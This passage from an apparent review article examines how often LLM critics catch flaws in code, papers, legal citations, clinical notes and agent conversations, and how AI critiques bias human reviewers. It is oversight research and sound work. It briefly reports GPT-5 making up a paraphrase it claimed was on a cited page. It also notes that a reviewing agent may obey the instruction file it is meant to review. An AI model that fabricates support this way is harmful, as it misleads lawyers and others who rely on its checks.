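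CriticGPT had an advantage because it had been trained on bugs of this kind. Ordinary ChatGPT had not been, but it also beat the contractors, even though the insertion procedure favoured bugs that an LLM critic sometimes missed. The researchers attribute most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: people wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge, for instance of a particular library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. They expect some people could have beaten the models. The contractors represented the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, and beating them is easier than beating the best reviewer a team could find.

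The published accounts differ on what one result compares. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with natural errors. OpenAI's web page also gives 63% for natural bugs, but as the share of cases in which raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both could be true, but it seems more likely that one misstates the comparison. Until OpenAI clears this up, it is safer not to cite the 63% as evidence that models beat people. The paper is clearer about inserted bugs, where raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Neither figure measures recall, since raters were told to value accuracy and brevity as well as completeness.

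McAleese and colleagues also had contractors edit critiques written by CriticGPT. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote unaided. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented problems but were no more comprehensive. The contractors therefore mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, which raised precision without raising recall.

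Most of the "flawless" ChatGPT answers in the audit weren't code, so the audit tested CriticGPT outside the kind of task it was trained on. Raters marked down 24% of the answers when they had critiques and 6% when they didn't, which is good evidence that the critic finds flaws that people miss. The audit can't measure recall, because people looked only at answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Raters may also have marked some answers down by mistake, since OpenAI acknowledges that invented problems sometimes mislead them. Answers whose critiques got high scores from the reward model were more likely to contain a real problem, so teams with little time can start with those.

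### Current recall on code

Pereira and colleagues tested four models on 174 Python changes, each with one known defect that had passed review. In one setup, the model read the change once and wrote its comments; in the other, it then reread the change to look for bugs it had missed. The best systems were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with rereading, which found 33.7% and 33.0% of the defects, averaged over three LLM judges.

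Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1%, although the judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A comment can be correct and helpful without concerning the defect that later caused trouble, so a team that measures its reviewer by asking developers whether they liked the comments could easily overlook a low detection rate. The 78.0% is also uncertain, because one of the three judges tended to call far more comments useful than another did, and their prompt reserved the noise label for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful.

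The 33% probably understates what a good critic can do now. The models are older than the current best, and they couldn't open other files or run code. More than a third of the changes come from a single project, the web framework Django. Each change has only one known defect, so the detection rate gives no credit for finding a different serious bug. Human reviewers had also missed these defects, so they may be harder to find than average. The stronger models found a larger share of the more severe defects. With the second look, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones.

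Newer models do much better in a test of security review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) traced 265 vulnerabilities in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, to the changes that introduced them or failed to remove them. Each agent received the change, the commit message and the whole repository, and had to explain the vulnerability's root cause. Grok 4.6 found 78.1%, GPT-6 sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%, with no significant difference among the four.

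GPT-5.6 sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, found 55.8% of the vulnerabilities with the same tools and effort setting as GPT-6 sol. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found. With progress this fast, a recall figure can be out of date within months, so a team should rerun its test whenever it changes models.

These agents were told to look for security problems, and the same instruction made a large difference to human reviewers, so the agents' recall could be lower in a general review. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, though a second judge agreed with 97% of its verdicts on non-empty reports.

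*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on changes that had gone through several rounds of comments and revisions. Recall ranged from 34% for Qwen3 Max to 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The known issues had all been raised by human reviewers, and about 65% of the issues concerned maintainability. The models also received the discussion so far, so their input already described any issue left over from an earlier round.

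Even so, models often lost track of those issues. Programmers who analysed the errors attributed 25% of the misses to a model dropping an unresolved issue from an earlier round, and 15% to a model treating a partial fix as complete. About a third of the false alarms were about flaws that the author had already fixed. A simple precaution is to keep the list of open findings outside the model and ask the model about each one by name after every revision.

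The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Zheng and colleagues also ran the models inside PR-Agent, a program that prepares a change for review and organises the model's comments. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from 63% to 27%, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell only from 46% to 44%. PR-Agent's designers made it for a single round of review, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, but the result is a good reason to test the complete setup a team will use.

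| Known flaws | What the critic received | Recall, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 174 defects that passed review | The change and its description | 7–34% |
| Issues that reviewers raised in 2,269 multi-round reviews | The change and the discussion so far | 34–63% |
| 265 security vulnerabilities | The change and the whole repository | 33–78% |
| 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed | A whole project, in small parts | 5–21% |

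The ranges for multi-round reviews and vulnerabilities exclude specialised review tools such as PR-Agent. The last row comes from *PROBE*, in which nobody told the critic where to look, whereas a security reviewer who receives a 300-line change already knows roughly where the flaw must be.

### Three Claude models at three levels of effort

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason and check before they answer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort. Coding agents had written the patches, all of which passed the benchmark's original tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests, but they had no internet access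 and couldn't see the tests that decided the labels.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches stopped (of 55) | Correct patches stopped (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 18 (33%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 30 (55%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 19 (35%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 22 (40%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 28 (51%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
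| Haiku, low | 12 (22%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 20 (36%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 27 (49%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

(A patch counts as stopped if the reviewer rejected it or returned no usable verdict, which happened in 15 of the 540 Sonnet and Haiku reviews and never with Opus.)

Low effort is a poor choice for all three models. At that setting, Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without any recorded reasoning. Most of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku gained more than Opus from the step from medium to high. Only the Opus part of the study was preregistered, and Sonnet's difference between low and high effort fell just short of the study's threshold for significance.

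The best setting in the table lets through 45% of the patches labelled wrong, but many of those labels are debatable. A model checked each failing test against the original request and judged that the request required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. It judged 14 unclear and 32 not required, and the remaining three had no failing test. At high effort, Opus stopped 5 of the 6 patches where the behaviour was required and 15 of the 32 where it was not. Its true recall could therefore be much higher than 55%, but six cases are too few to be sure, since the 95% interval for 5 out of 6 runs from 44% to 97%.

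The reviewers also noticed more defects than their verdicts suggest. Across all nine settings, they accepted the patch in 290 of their 495 reviews of wrong patches, and in 111 of those 290 the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. Another 146 reviews described the defect and rejected the patch. The reviewers therefore described the defect in 52% of the 495 reviews, but both described it and rejected the patch in only 29%. Language models classified the comments and no person checked the classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, a team that discards the comments whenever the verdict is "pass" will probably miss real defects that the reviewers found.

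Given only the text of each request, Opus reproduced about two-thirds of the lines in the official fixes that weren't already in the request. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for requests whose fix it recalled completely, compared with 31% for the others. This runs against the common worry that a model will score too well on public test material if it saw the answers in training. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may approve a patch because it resembles the remembered fix. The requests whose fixes it recalled may also be harder to review.

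### Choosing an operating point

A critic's operating point is its balance between missed flaws and false alarms. A team can shift that balance by changing how many findings people read, how many times the critic reads the output, and how strictly it judges.

**Number of findings.** In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 sol described the vulnerability somewhere in its report 76% of the time, but in its first finding only 45–57% of the time. The range is wide because the judge didn't always record which finding it had credited. A developer who reads only the first finding therefore misses between a quarter and two-fifths of the vulnerabilities that the full report describes.

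Security review tools can raise or lower a model's recall. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost. It found six vulnerabilities that none of the eight models had found with ordinary tools, but each report that included one of them listed more than a dozen findings to check.

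When Paina and colleagues asked a single agent session to audit a whole project, it reported only a handful of bugs and found less than 1% of the known ones. Dividing the 20 projects into 740 small groups of files, with a separate session for each, raised recall (the share of known bugs found) roughly tenfold. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort setting from lowest to highest also increased recall, from 5.3% to 17.3%, but raised the cost of the whole audit from $8 to $131.

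Merging several runs can raise recall. Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the known bugs in an average run and 26.7% in five runs together. Keeping only the findings that recur in every run raises precision instead. For Pereira and colleagues' models, the second look added 3 to 13 points of recall, depending on the model and the judge, and slightly raised the share of useful comments.

Repeating a review may improve a verdict less than it improves a list of findings. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, none of its verdicts changed. But eight readings nearly tripled the share of defective programs that Dong's auditor blocked, so a few repeats are worth trying on a test set before you pay for them on every output.

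**Strictness.** Requiring a critic to explain its verdict and propose a fix can make it reject far more correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python functions, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met a written requirement. The models couldn't run the code. The table gives the results for two of them on one of the three sets of tasks.

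| The prompt asks for | GPT-4o: correct code rejected | GPT-4o: buggy code accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct code rejected | Claude Sonnet 4.5: buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 0% | 36.0% | 0.6% |

The longest prompt made GPT-4o catch four more buggy functions and reject 77 more correct ones, or about 19 extra wrong rejections for each extra bug caught. These counts come from equal numbers of correct and buggy functions. If only one function in ten were buggy, GPT-4o would wrongly reject about 170 more functions for each extra bug it caught.

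Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code alleged a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. A good remedy is to require the critic to supply an input that makes the program fail, and then to run the program on that input. Jin and Chen propose a version in which a program tests both the original code and the critic's suggested fix.

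The Claude 5.5 reviewers could run code, and in 216 of their 232 rejections they gave a concrete input with its output or the result of a command. In most settings, they rejected only two to four of the 35 correct patches. They are also newer models and were prompted to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from running code.

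Test sets usually contain a far larger share of bad outputs than real work does, so they understate how much trouble false alarms cause in practice. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests. At that rate, 1,000 such patches would include about 167 wrong ones and 833 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches stopped | Correct patches stopped | Cost of 1,000 reviews |
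|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, medium | 61 | 167 | $4 |
| Haiku, high | 82 | 95 | $8 |
| Opus, medium | 88 | 48 | $95 |

Compared with Haiku at medium effort, Opus at medium effort costs $91 more, stops 27 more wrong patches and wrongly stops 119 fewer correct ones. If a developer needs ten minutes to clear each false alarm, Opus saves about 20 hours of work, so Haiku is much more expensive overall. The calculation rests on very few correct patches (2 and 7 out of 35), and a team should redo it with its own test set. Still, the model's price will often be a small part of the total cost.

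Even Opus at medium effort accepts 79 of the wrong patches. The share of accepted patches that are correct rises from 83% without a reviewer to 91% with one.

### Finding serious bugs with low recall

In October 2026, the programming language PHP received emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using models from OpenAI and Google. Such discoveries show that AI audits can find serious bugs that people have overlooked, but not that they find most of those bugs.

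The audits found all of the code's critical flaws if there were just those two, but only 5% if there were 40. Readers can't tell from news reports how many there were, and audits that find nothing are rarely reported.

A critic with very low recall will probably still find something if there are enough flaws. Suppose a program contains 100 serious flaws and a critic has a 2% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The critic has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

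Paina and colleagues' results show the same thing on real code. In the run with the highest recall, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 8,285 bugs. If about 85% of them were real, as in the sample the researchers checked across models, it found around 7,000 real bugs in 20 projects. But it missed about 1,950 of the 2,457 bugs the maintainers later fixed.

The 21% is the model's recall on bugs that somebody cared enough about to fix, not on every bug in the code. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents report would stay unfixed for at least ten years. Some of those may be serious bugs that nobody has noticed, and many are probably too minor to bother with.

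Low recall matters most when an audit finds nothing. If a program has three serious flaws and the critic's misses are independent, a critic that finds each flaw with a probability of 21% will miss all three about half the time (0.79³ = 49%). With a recall of 76%, like GPT-6 sol's on vulnerabilities in single changes, it would miss all three only 1.4% of the time. Misses usually aren't independent, since a critic that lacks the knowledge to spot one flaw may well miss a similar one. A team can estimate roughly how much to trust a clean report by inserting a few serious flaws into a copy of the code before the audit and counting how many the critic reports.

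## Kinds of flaw that LLM critics miss

A critic with 70% recall may find nearly every flaw of one kind and almost none of another. Like a human reviewer, a language model can miss a kind of flaw because nobody asked it to look for it, or because it wouldn't recognise it. Missing information is a bigger problem for models than for people, because a human reviewer can ask a colleague what the program is for, while a model usually sees only what is in its prompt or what it's allowed to open. The critics in CR-Bench-v2, for instance, couldn't open any other file in the project.

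A team can tell these causes apart by rerunning the critic on the flaws it missed, once with more of the relevant material and once with the kind of flaw named in the prompt. A third, unchanged run shows how many it catches by chance. If neither change helps, the model probably lacks the ability, and the team needs a stronger model or a check that doesn't depend on reading.

### Material the critic never saw

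*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a flaw that an LLM judge missed because it couldn't see the assistant's sources. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't settle the question, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. The judge read only the answer and found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The same judge noticed the contradiction once it could read the passages.

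Three judges also assessed 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims they flagged and the share of good claims they accepted, was 57–59% without the documents and 78–80% with them. Guessing scores 50%. With or without the documents, the judges scored within about two points of each other, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a stronger model is a poor substitute for supplying the source.

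A judge without the source text can still have high recall if it flags most sentences, including correct ones. On news summaries, a judge without the original article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones, so a team that measured only recall would have concluded that the article made the judge slightly worse.

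Adding the wrong material can make a critic worse. When the researchers gave the judge a correct, human-written summary along with the article, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%, presumably because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. For questions with a single right answer, a reference answer worked better than the source text (92% balanced accuracy against 85%). A research report can be right in many ways, so the critic should get the sources the report relies on, not another report on the same topic.

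The critic can check an output's claims without reading those sources in full. When the judge was given only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source text, it kept 98% of its recall and raised slightly more false alarms. This shortcut is much riskier for finding what an output leaves out, because the omitted facts may be in the other 89%.

Feedback from a critic that lacks relevant information can make a revised output worse than the original. In one test, models revised their answers to tasks with definite requirements, such as a word limit. Feedback from a critic that saw only the answer lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. Feedback from a critic that saw the user's request but not the requirements lowered the share nearly as much.

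Only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met the criterion they had set in advance, and they acknowledge that most of their theory's numerical predictions failed. The measurements deserve more trust than the theory, and the benefit of the source held for all three judges.

### Flaws that nobody named

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data to see how much money it would have made. Backtests are easy to rig by accident, for instance by letting the strategy use prices that weren't yet known at the time of the trade. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 pairs of backtests. The two backtests in each pair differed in one detail, which gave one of them one of eight kinds of flaw and left the other sound. Each backtest came as a prose description and as code. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the main critic, audited them once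 with an open prompt and once with a prompt that listed the eight kinds of flaw.

| | Open prompt, prose | Open prompt, code | Prompt with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample preprocessing | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 in both forms |
| Fitting the strategy to one type of market | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 in both forms |
| The other six kinds | 35 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 in both forms |
| False alarms on sound backtests | 18 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 1 of 48 in prose, 10 of 48 in code |

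Full-sample preprocessing means preparing the data with statistics from the whole period, such as an average that includes months whose data the strategy isn't supposed to use. DeepSeek had the information it needed and could recognise this flaw, since it found every case once the prompt named it, but it didn't raise the flaw unprompted. There were only six cases, but the gap between the two prompts is too large to put down to chance. The flaws were also graded as obvious, moderate or subtle, and the grade made almost no difference to detection under the open prompt.

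Part of the gap may come from the scoring program, which matched answers against fixed labels and a table of synonyms. A model that hadn't seen the label could have described the right error in words the program didn't recognise. DeepSeek also flagged nearly all the sound code under the open prompt, so it probably objected to most of the flawed code too but named the wrong problem.

The list covered exactly the eight kinds of flaw in the test, so the experiment can't show whether a list makes a critic overlook flaws that aren't on it. Until someone tests that, it seems safest to run the critic once with a list of known problems and once without.

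The list also cut false alarms. When the prompt added that sound backtests were common, DeepSeek flagged none of the 48 sound programs and still found every flaw. With the same prompt, however, GPT-4o mini flagged 38 of the 48 sound programs. Casting DeepSeek as a "skeptical reviewer" brought back five false alarms. In many of the study's false alarms, the model had flagged a safeguard, such as a line that set realistic trading costs.

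### Errors in research papers

Nguyen and colleagues ran a test with errors planted in scientific papers and got the best results from GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a University of Chicago lab. The program reads a paper one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. The table compares this setup with GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper in response to a single prompt.

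| Kind of error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small mathematical edits | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

OpenAIReview's way of reading helped with errors that a reader can spot only by connecting different parts of a paper. It barely helped with small mathematical edits, such as a flipped sign or a changed index, which a careful reader can catch within a single equation. Missing context can't explain why it missed these, and its prompt included an explicit instruction to look for mathematical errors.

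The remaining explanations are a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Every model ran with its reasoning mode off, and checking an equation often means working it out again. The obvious first test is therefore to turn reasoning on, and the next is to have the critic recompute equations with software. Some of the misses may also come from flaws in the answer key, because the invalid errors in the hand-checked sample were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims.

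Nguyen and colleagues also compared AI comments with the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems wrote 68% of the comments about experiments and 65% about mathematics. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper received comments from both people and AI systems, another 9 from people only and another 15 from AI systems only.

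This doesn't show that models can't judge novelty, because OpenAIReview's main prompt asks for specific problems in one passage at a time, and the comparison excluded the program's overall assessment. The shares also don't measure recall, but they suggest that a team that wants an opinion on a paper's originality should ask for one separately, or ask a person.

### Flawed experiment designs

*Tampered ML* tests whether models can catch a bad experiment before anyone runs it. Models pick the sounder of two designs in each of 1,858 pairs based on published papers. The other design has a planted flaw, which usually affects about 2% of the text. The flaw might give one method more tuning than the other or let test data leak into training. A model gets credit only if it chooses the sounder design in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

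When models scored each design separately, as a real reviewer usually must, Opus 5 did best, but it rated the original above the flawed version in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of these failures occur because the models don't look for flaws. On a set of harder design pairs, models did better when told that one design had a flaw, and better still when told the flaw's category. But in many cases the models had already identified the flaw and discounted it. One identified a design that leaked information to the method under test, but still preferred it because the design disclosed the leak. Others accepted a flaw because it was common practice in the field.

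Shen and colleagues' code reviewers likewise often described a defect and then accepted the patch. Such a critic needs more help weighing flaws than finding them. In *Tampered ML*, giving the model separate reviews of the two designs, with weaknesses sorted by severity, helped even without revealing that either design had been altered.

It is hard to infer everyday recall from the 77.9% score. The researchers removed pairs that were easy for several models, so the score underestimates recall on planted flaws in general. They also estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid. People checked some of the pairs that three leading models all got wrong and confirmed only 66% of them, so some apparent misses are reasonable disagreements.

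### Real citations to the wrong page

Software can easily detect a citation to a nonexistent court case by searching a database, but it is harder to detect that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in American court opinions and legal briefs and asked 14 model configurations whether each citation supported the sentence it was attached to. If a citation named a page, the prompt included the text of that page.

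The models caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When a citation pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They had the information they needed but tended to accept any page on the right topic.

In one example, a sentence quoted a ruling that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the page it cited described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a paraphrase of the quotation, which it claimed was on the page. It gave similar explanations in about two-thirds of the misses, and these could easily mislead a lawyer who didn't open the page.

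Many of the altered citations came with a verbatim quotation. In 92% of these that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words weren't on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of them, so it makes sense to run one before asking a model.

Verma also tried a prompt that told models to check quotations and to accept a citation only if the page itself supported the claim. This raised recall on wrong pages by 7 to 36 percentage points, so the original instructions were part of the problem, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 25 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best tradeoff on the briefs, with recall rising from 54% to 77% and false alarms from 5.4% to 7.1%. More reasoning also helped, but GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions under the original prompt. Some of those pages may have supported the claim by chance, because legal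 analysts agreed with the study's labels only 84–88% of the time.

### Omissions

To notice that something is missing, a critic has to work out what the output should have contained. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes omissions in AI-written medical summaries harder to catch than invented facts. A doctor can follow a link to check a suspicious statement, but the only complete check for omissions is to read the patient's whole record, which defeats the purpose of the summary. All eight clinicians in an ongoing interview study raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

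Omissions may well be a larger problem than errors in what a model states. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of medical answers by six models, every model did more harm on average through what it left out than through what it stated. An LLM judge scored the harm, so the scores for omissions could be too low if the judge overlooked some.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the problem by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. On pull requests, the best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 40%. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead, all three models tested scored at least 86%. A basic file-comparison program would make no mistakes on either task.

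Marking each place where text had been deleted raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests from 36% to 65%. Fu and colleagues suspect that models struggle to notice deletions because there is no text left to attend to. But the markers also show the model where to look, so this test can't confirm the explanation. Current models are much stronger than those from early 2025 and may find this task easy.

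Newer tests still show that LLM judges detect additions much better than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared eight LLM judge setups on AI-written clinical notes, using a score where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.79–0.94 at telling notes with added or altered facts from clean ones, but only 0.50–0.63 for notes with omissions. A judge asked only whether a note was faithful scored exactly 0.5 on omissions, which makes sense because an incomplete note can be entirely true. Telling a judge to look for omissions is not enough, since the best design also asked about completeness and drew eight samples from the model, yet reached only 0.63.

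A judge can find omissions more easily by checking the output against a list of facts that should be present, one by one. But someone has to write the list, and models aren't good at noticing gaps in lists either. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys that were supposed to contain every acceptable answer. They caught 71–86% of the wrong answers added to the keys, but only 10–15% of the valid answers removed from them. A larger model found more of the missing answers only by proposing many additions that didn't belong.

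A team should therefore draw up the list from the original request and the source material, preferably before anyone reads the output, and have a person check it. For a coding task, the list might be the requirements in the specification.

### Missing and unwarranted rules in instruction files

Many projects have a file of written rules for coding agents, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. A rule can be unnecessary even if it is spelled correctly and contradicts nothing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* sorted human reviewers' concerns about such files into 16 categories. It then checked how many of those concerns three AI agents raised when they reviewed the same changes with access to the whole project. OpenCode found 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%.

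| Type of concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation: structure or formatting | 76 | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness: can't be executed, inconsistent, inaccurate, outdated, invented | 551 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Coverage: too long, too vague, incomplete | 835 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Effect on the agent: rule won't load, wrong mechanism, insecure | 137 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
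| Justification: wrong place, wrong audience, trivial, unwarranted | 370 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

(Some concerns belong to two categories, so the numbers add up to more than 1,912.)

The researchers conclude that AI reviewers are structurally blind to questions of judgement, such as whether a rule should exist. The table gives only limited support for this. Apart from formatting, the agents did worst on justification, and between them they found only one of the 146 concerns about trivial rules. But they also missed almost every formatting problem, even though models are generally thought able to spot typos. They also found none of the 38 concerns about invented content, some of which they could have checked by looking for a file in the project.

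Low effort explains some of these misses. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't engage with the instructions. The agents used their built-in review commands, which are meant mainly for code, and the study didn't test a prompt that named the 16 categories. The backtest results suggest that such a prompt could make a large difference.

The study's strict matching rule probably lowered the scores too. A second human reviewer might also have scored low against the answer key, which contained only concerns that people had raised, but the study didn't test this. Still, all three agents missed every concern in 78% of the pull requests, and strict matching alone is unlikely to explain that.

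Some concerns depended on information that the agents lacked because no file contains it. For example, the maintainers decide whether they want AI agents to use a certain feature. An AI reviewer can ask them about each new rule, but it can't find the answer by reading more of the project. An agent may also load the instruction file as its own instructions and obey the rules it is supposed to review. Giving it the file as ordinary text in a separate workspace should reduce this risk.

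### Flaws spread over a conversation

Critics can see some flaws only by comparing several messages. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, a customer with a full cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway. A critic can't judge the agent's reply without knowing what is in the cart.

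The automated check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the LLM judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In one batch, it caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found, and in a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects. These figures therefore don't measure the judge's recall.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But the only categories on its scoring form were the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice, and none of them stopped a conversation from passing.

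The judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations, but this doesn't mean it had high recall, because nobody checked how many of its notes were right. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), so many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues argue that judges do worse the more messages a defect spans. This is plausible, and Zheng and colleagues' critics also lost track of issues from earlier rounds of code review. But Zhang and colleagues' paper rates detection of each kind of defect in words such as "medium" and "very low", without counts. They propose showing the judge the cart before and after each message, adding the missing categories, and letting a serious note fail the conversation. They didn't test these changes, but letting a serious note fail the conversation takes little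 work, and a team can check in an afternoon whether its own critic's findings reach anyone.

### Causes and remedies

The figures in the table come from different models and scoring methods, so they can't be used to rank the kinds of flaw by difficulty.

| Kind of flaw | How much critics found | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of an unseen source | 57–59% balanced accuracy (guessing: 50%) | Missing information | Supplying the source: 78–80% |
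| Full-sample preprocessing in a backtest | 0 of 6 in prose, 1 of 6 in code | Nobody named it | Listing the kinds of flaw: 6 of 6 in both |
| Small mathematical edits in papers | 47% | Ability, or too little reasoning | Reasoning mode or recalculation (untested) |
| Flawed experiment design | 69% of pairs ranked correctly (guessing: 50%) | Not looking, or excusing a flaw it noticed | Naming the category, or sorting weaknesses by severity |
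| Real citation to the wrong page | 37–83% | Accepting any page on the right topic | Asking whether the page supports the claim: 7–36 points more, with more false alarms |
| Omission from a clinical note | 0.50–0.63 (guessing: 0.5) | Nothing in the text to react to | Checking a list of required facts one by one |
| Missing or unwarranted rule in an instruction file | 1–4% of human concerns | Low effort, no specific prompt, and unwritten knowledge | Naming the categories and asking maintainers (untested) |
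| Error spread over a conversation | 0 of 23 stopped by the gate; the judge's own recall is unknown | No suitable category, and a gate that ignored the judge | More categories, and a gate that uses them (untested) |

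## Showing reviewers the model's answer or an AI critique

A team that has both a human reviewer and an LLM critic must decide whether the reviewer reads the AI critique before the output, after it or not at all. This choice can change how much the reviewer finds, because someone who has already seen a verdict or a list of flaws may search less or search in different places.

### Two biases in one review

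In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put a bug into a program that converts ordinary numbers into other formats, such as binary and Roman numerals. The bug made the program use base 8 when a user asked for hexadecimal (base 16). ChatGPT reviewed the program and missed the bug.

Suppose a reviewer reads ChatGPT's critique first. It raises several plausible points but doesn't mention hexadecimal, so the reviewer assumes the conversion works and doesn't check it. This is automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's output is right and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't.

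A second reviewer makes the same assumption but runs a quick test. They convert 7, get "7" and feel reassured. But 7 looks the same in base 8 and base 16, so this test couldn't have exposed the bug. Converting 10 would have, because the program would have printed "12" instead of "A". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes and to give it too much weight. It can be harder to notice than automation bias, because the reviewer did check something.

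### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how well people judge a model they know is usually but not always right.

In the first, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They gave their own best guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They couldn't look anything up. The instructions suggested ways to expose mistakes, such as restarting the conversation and asking again. When the researchers asked the model beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

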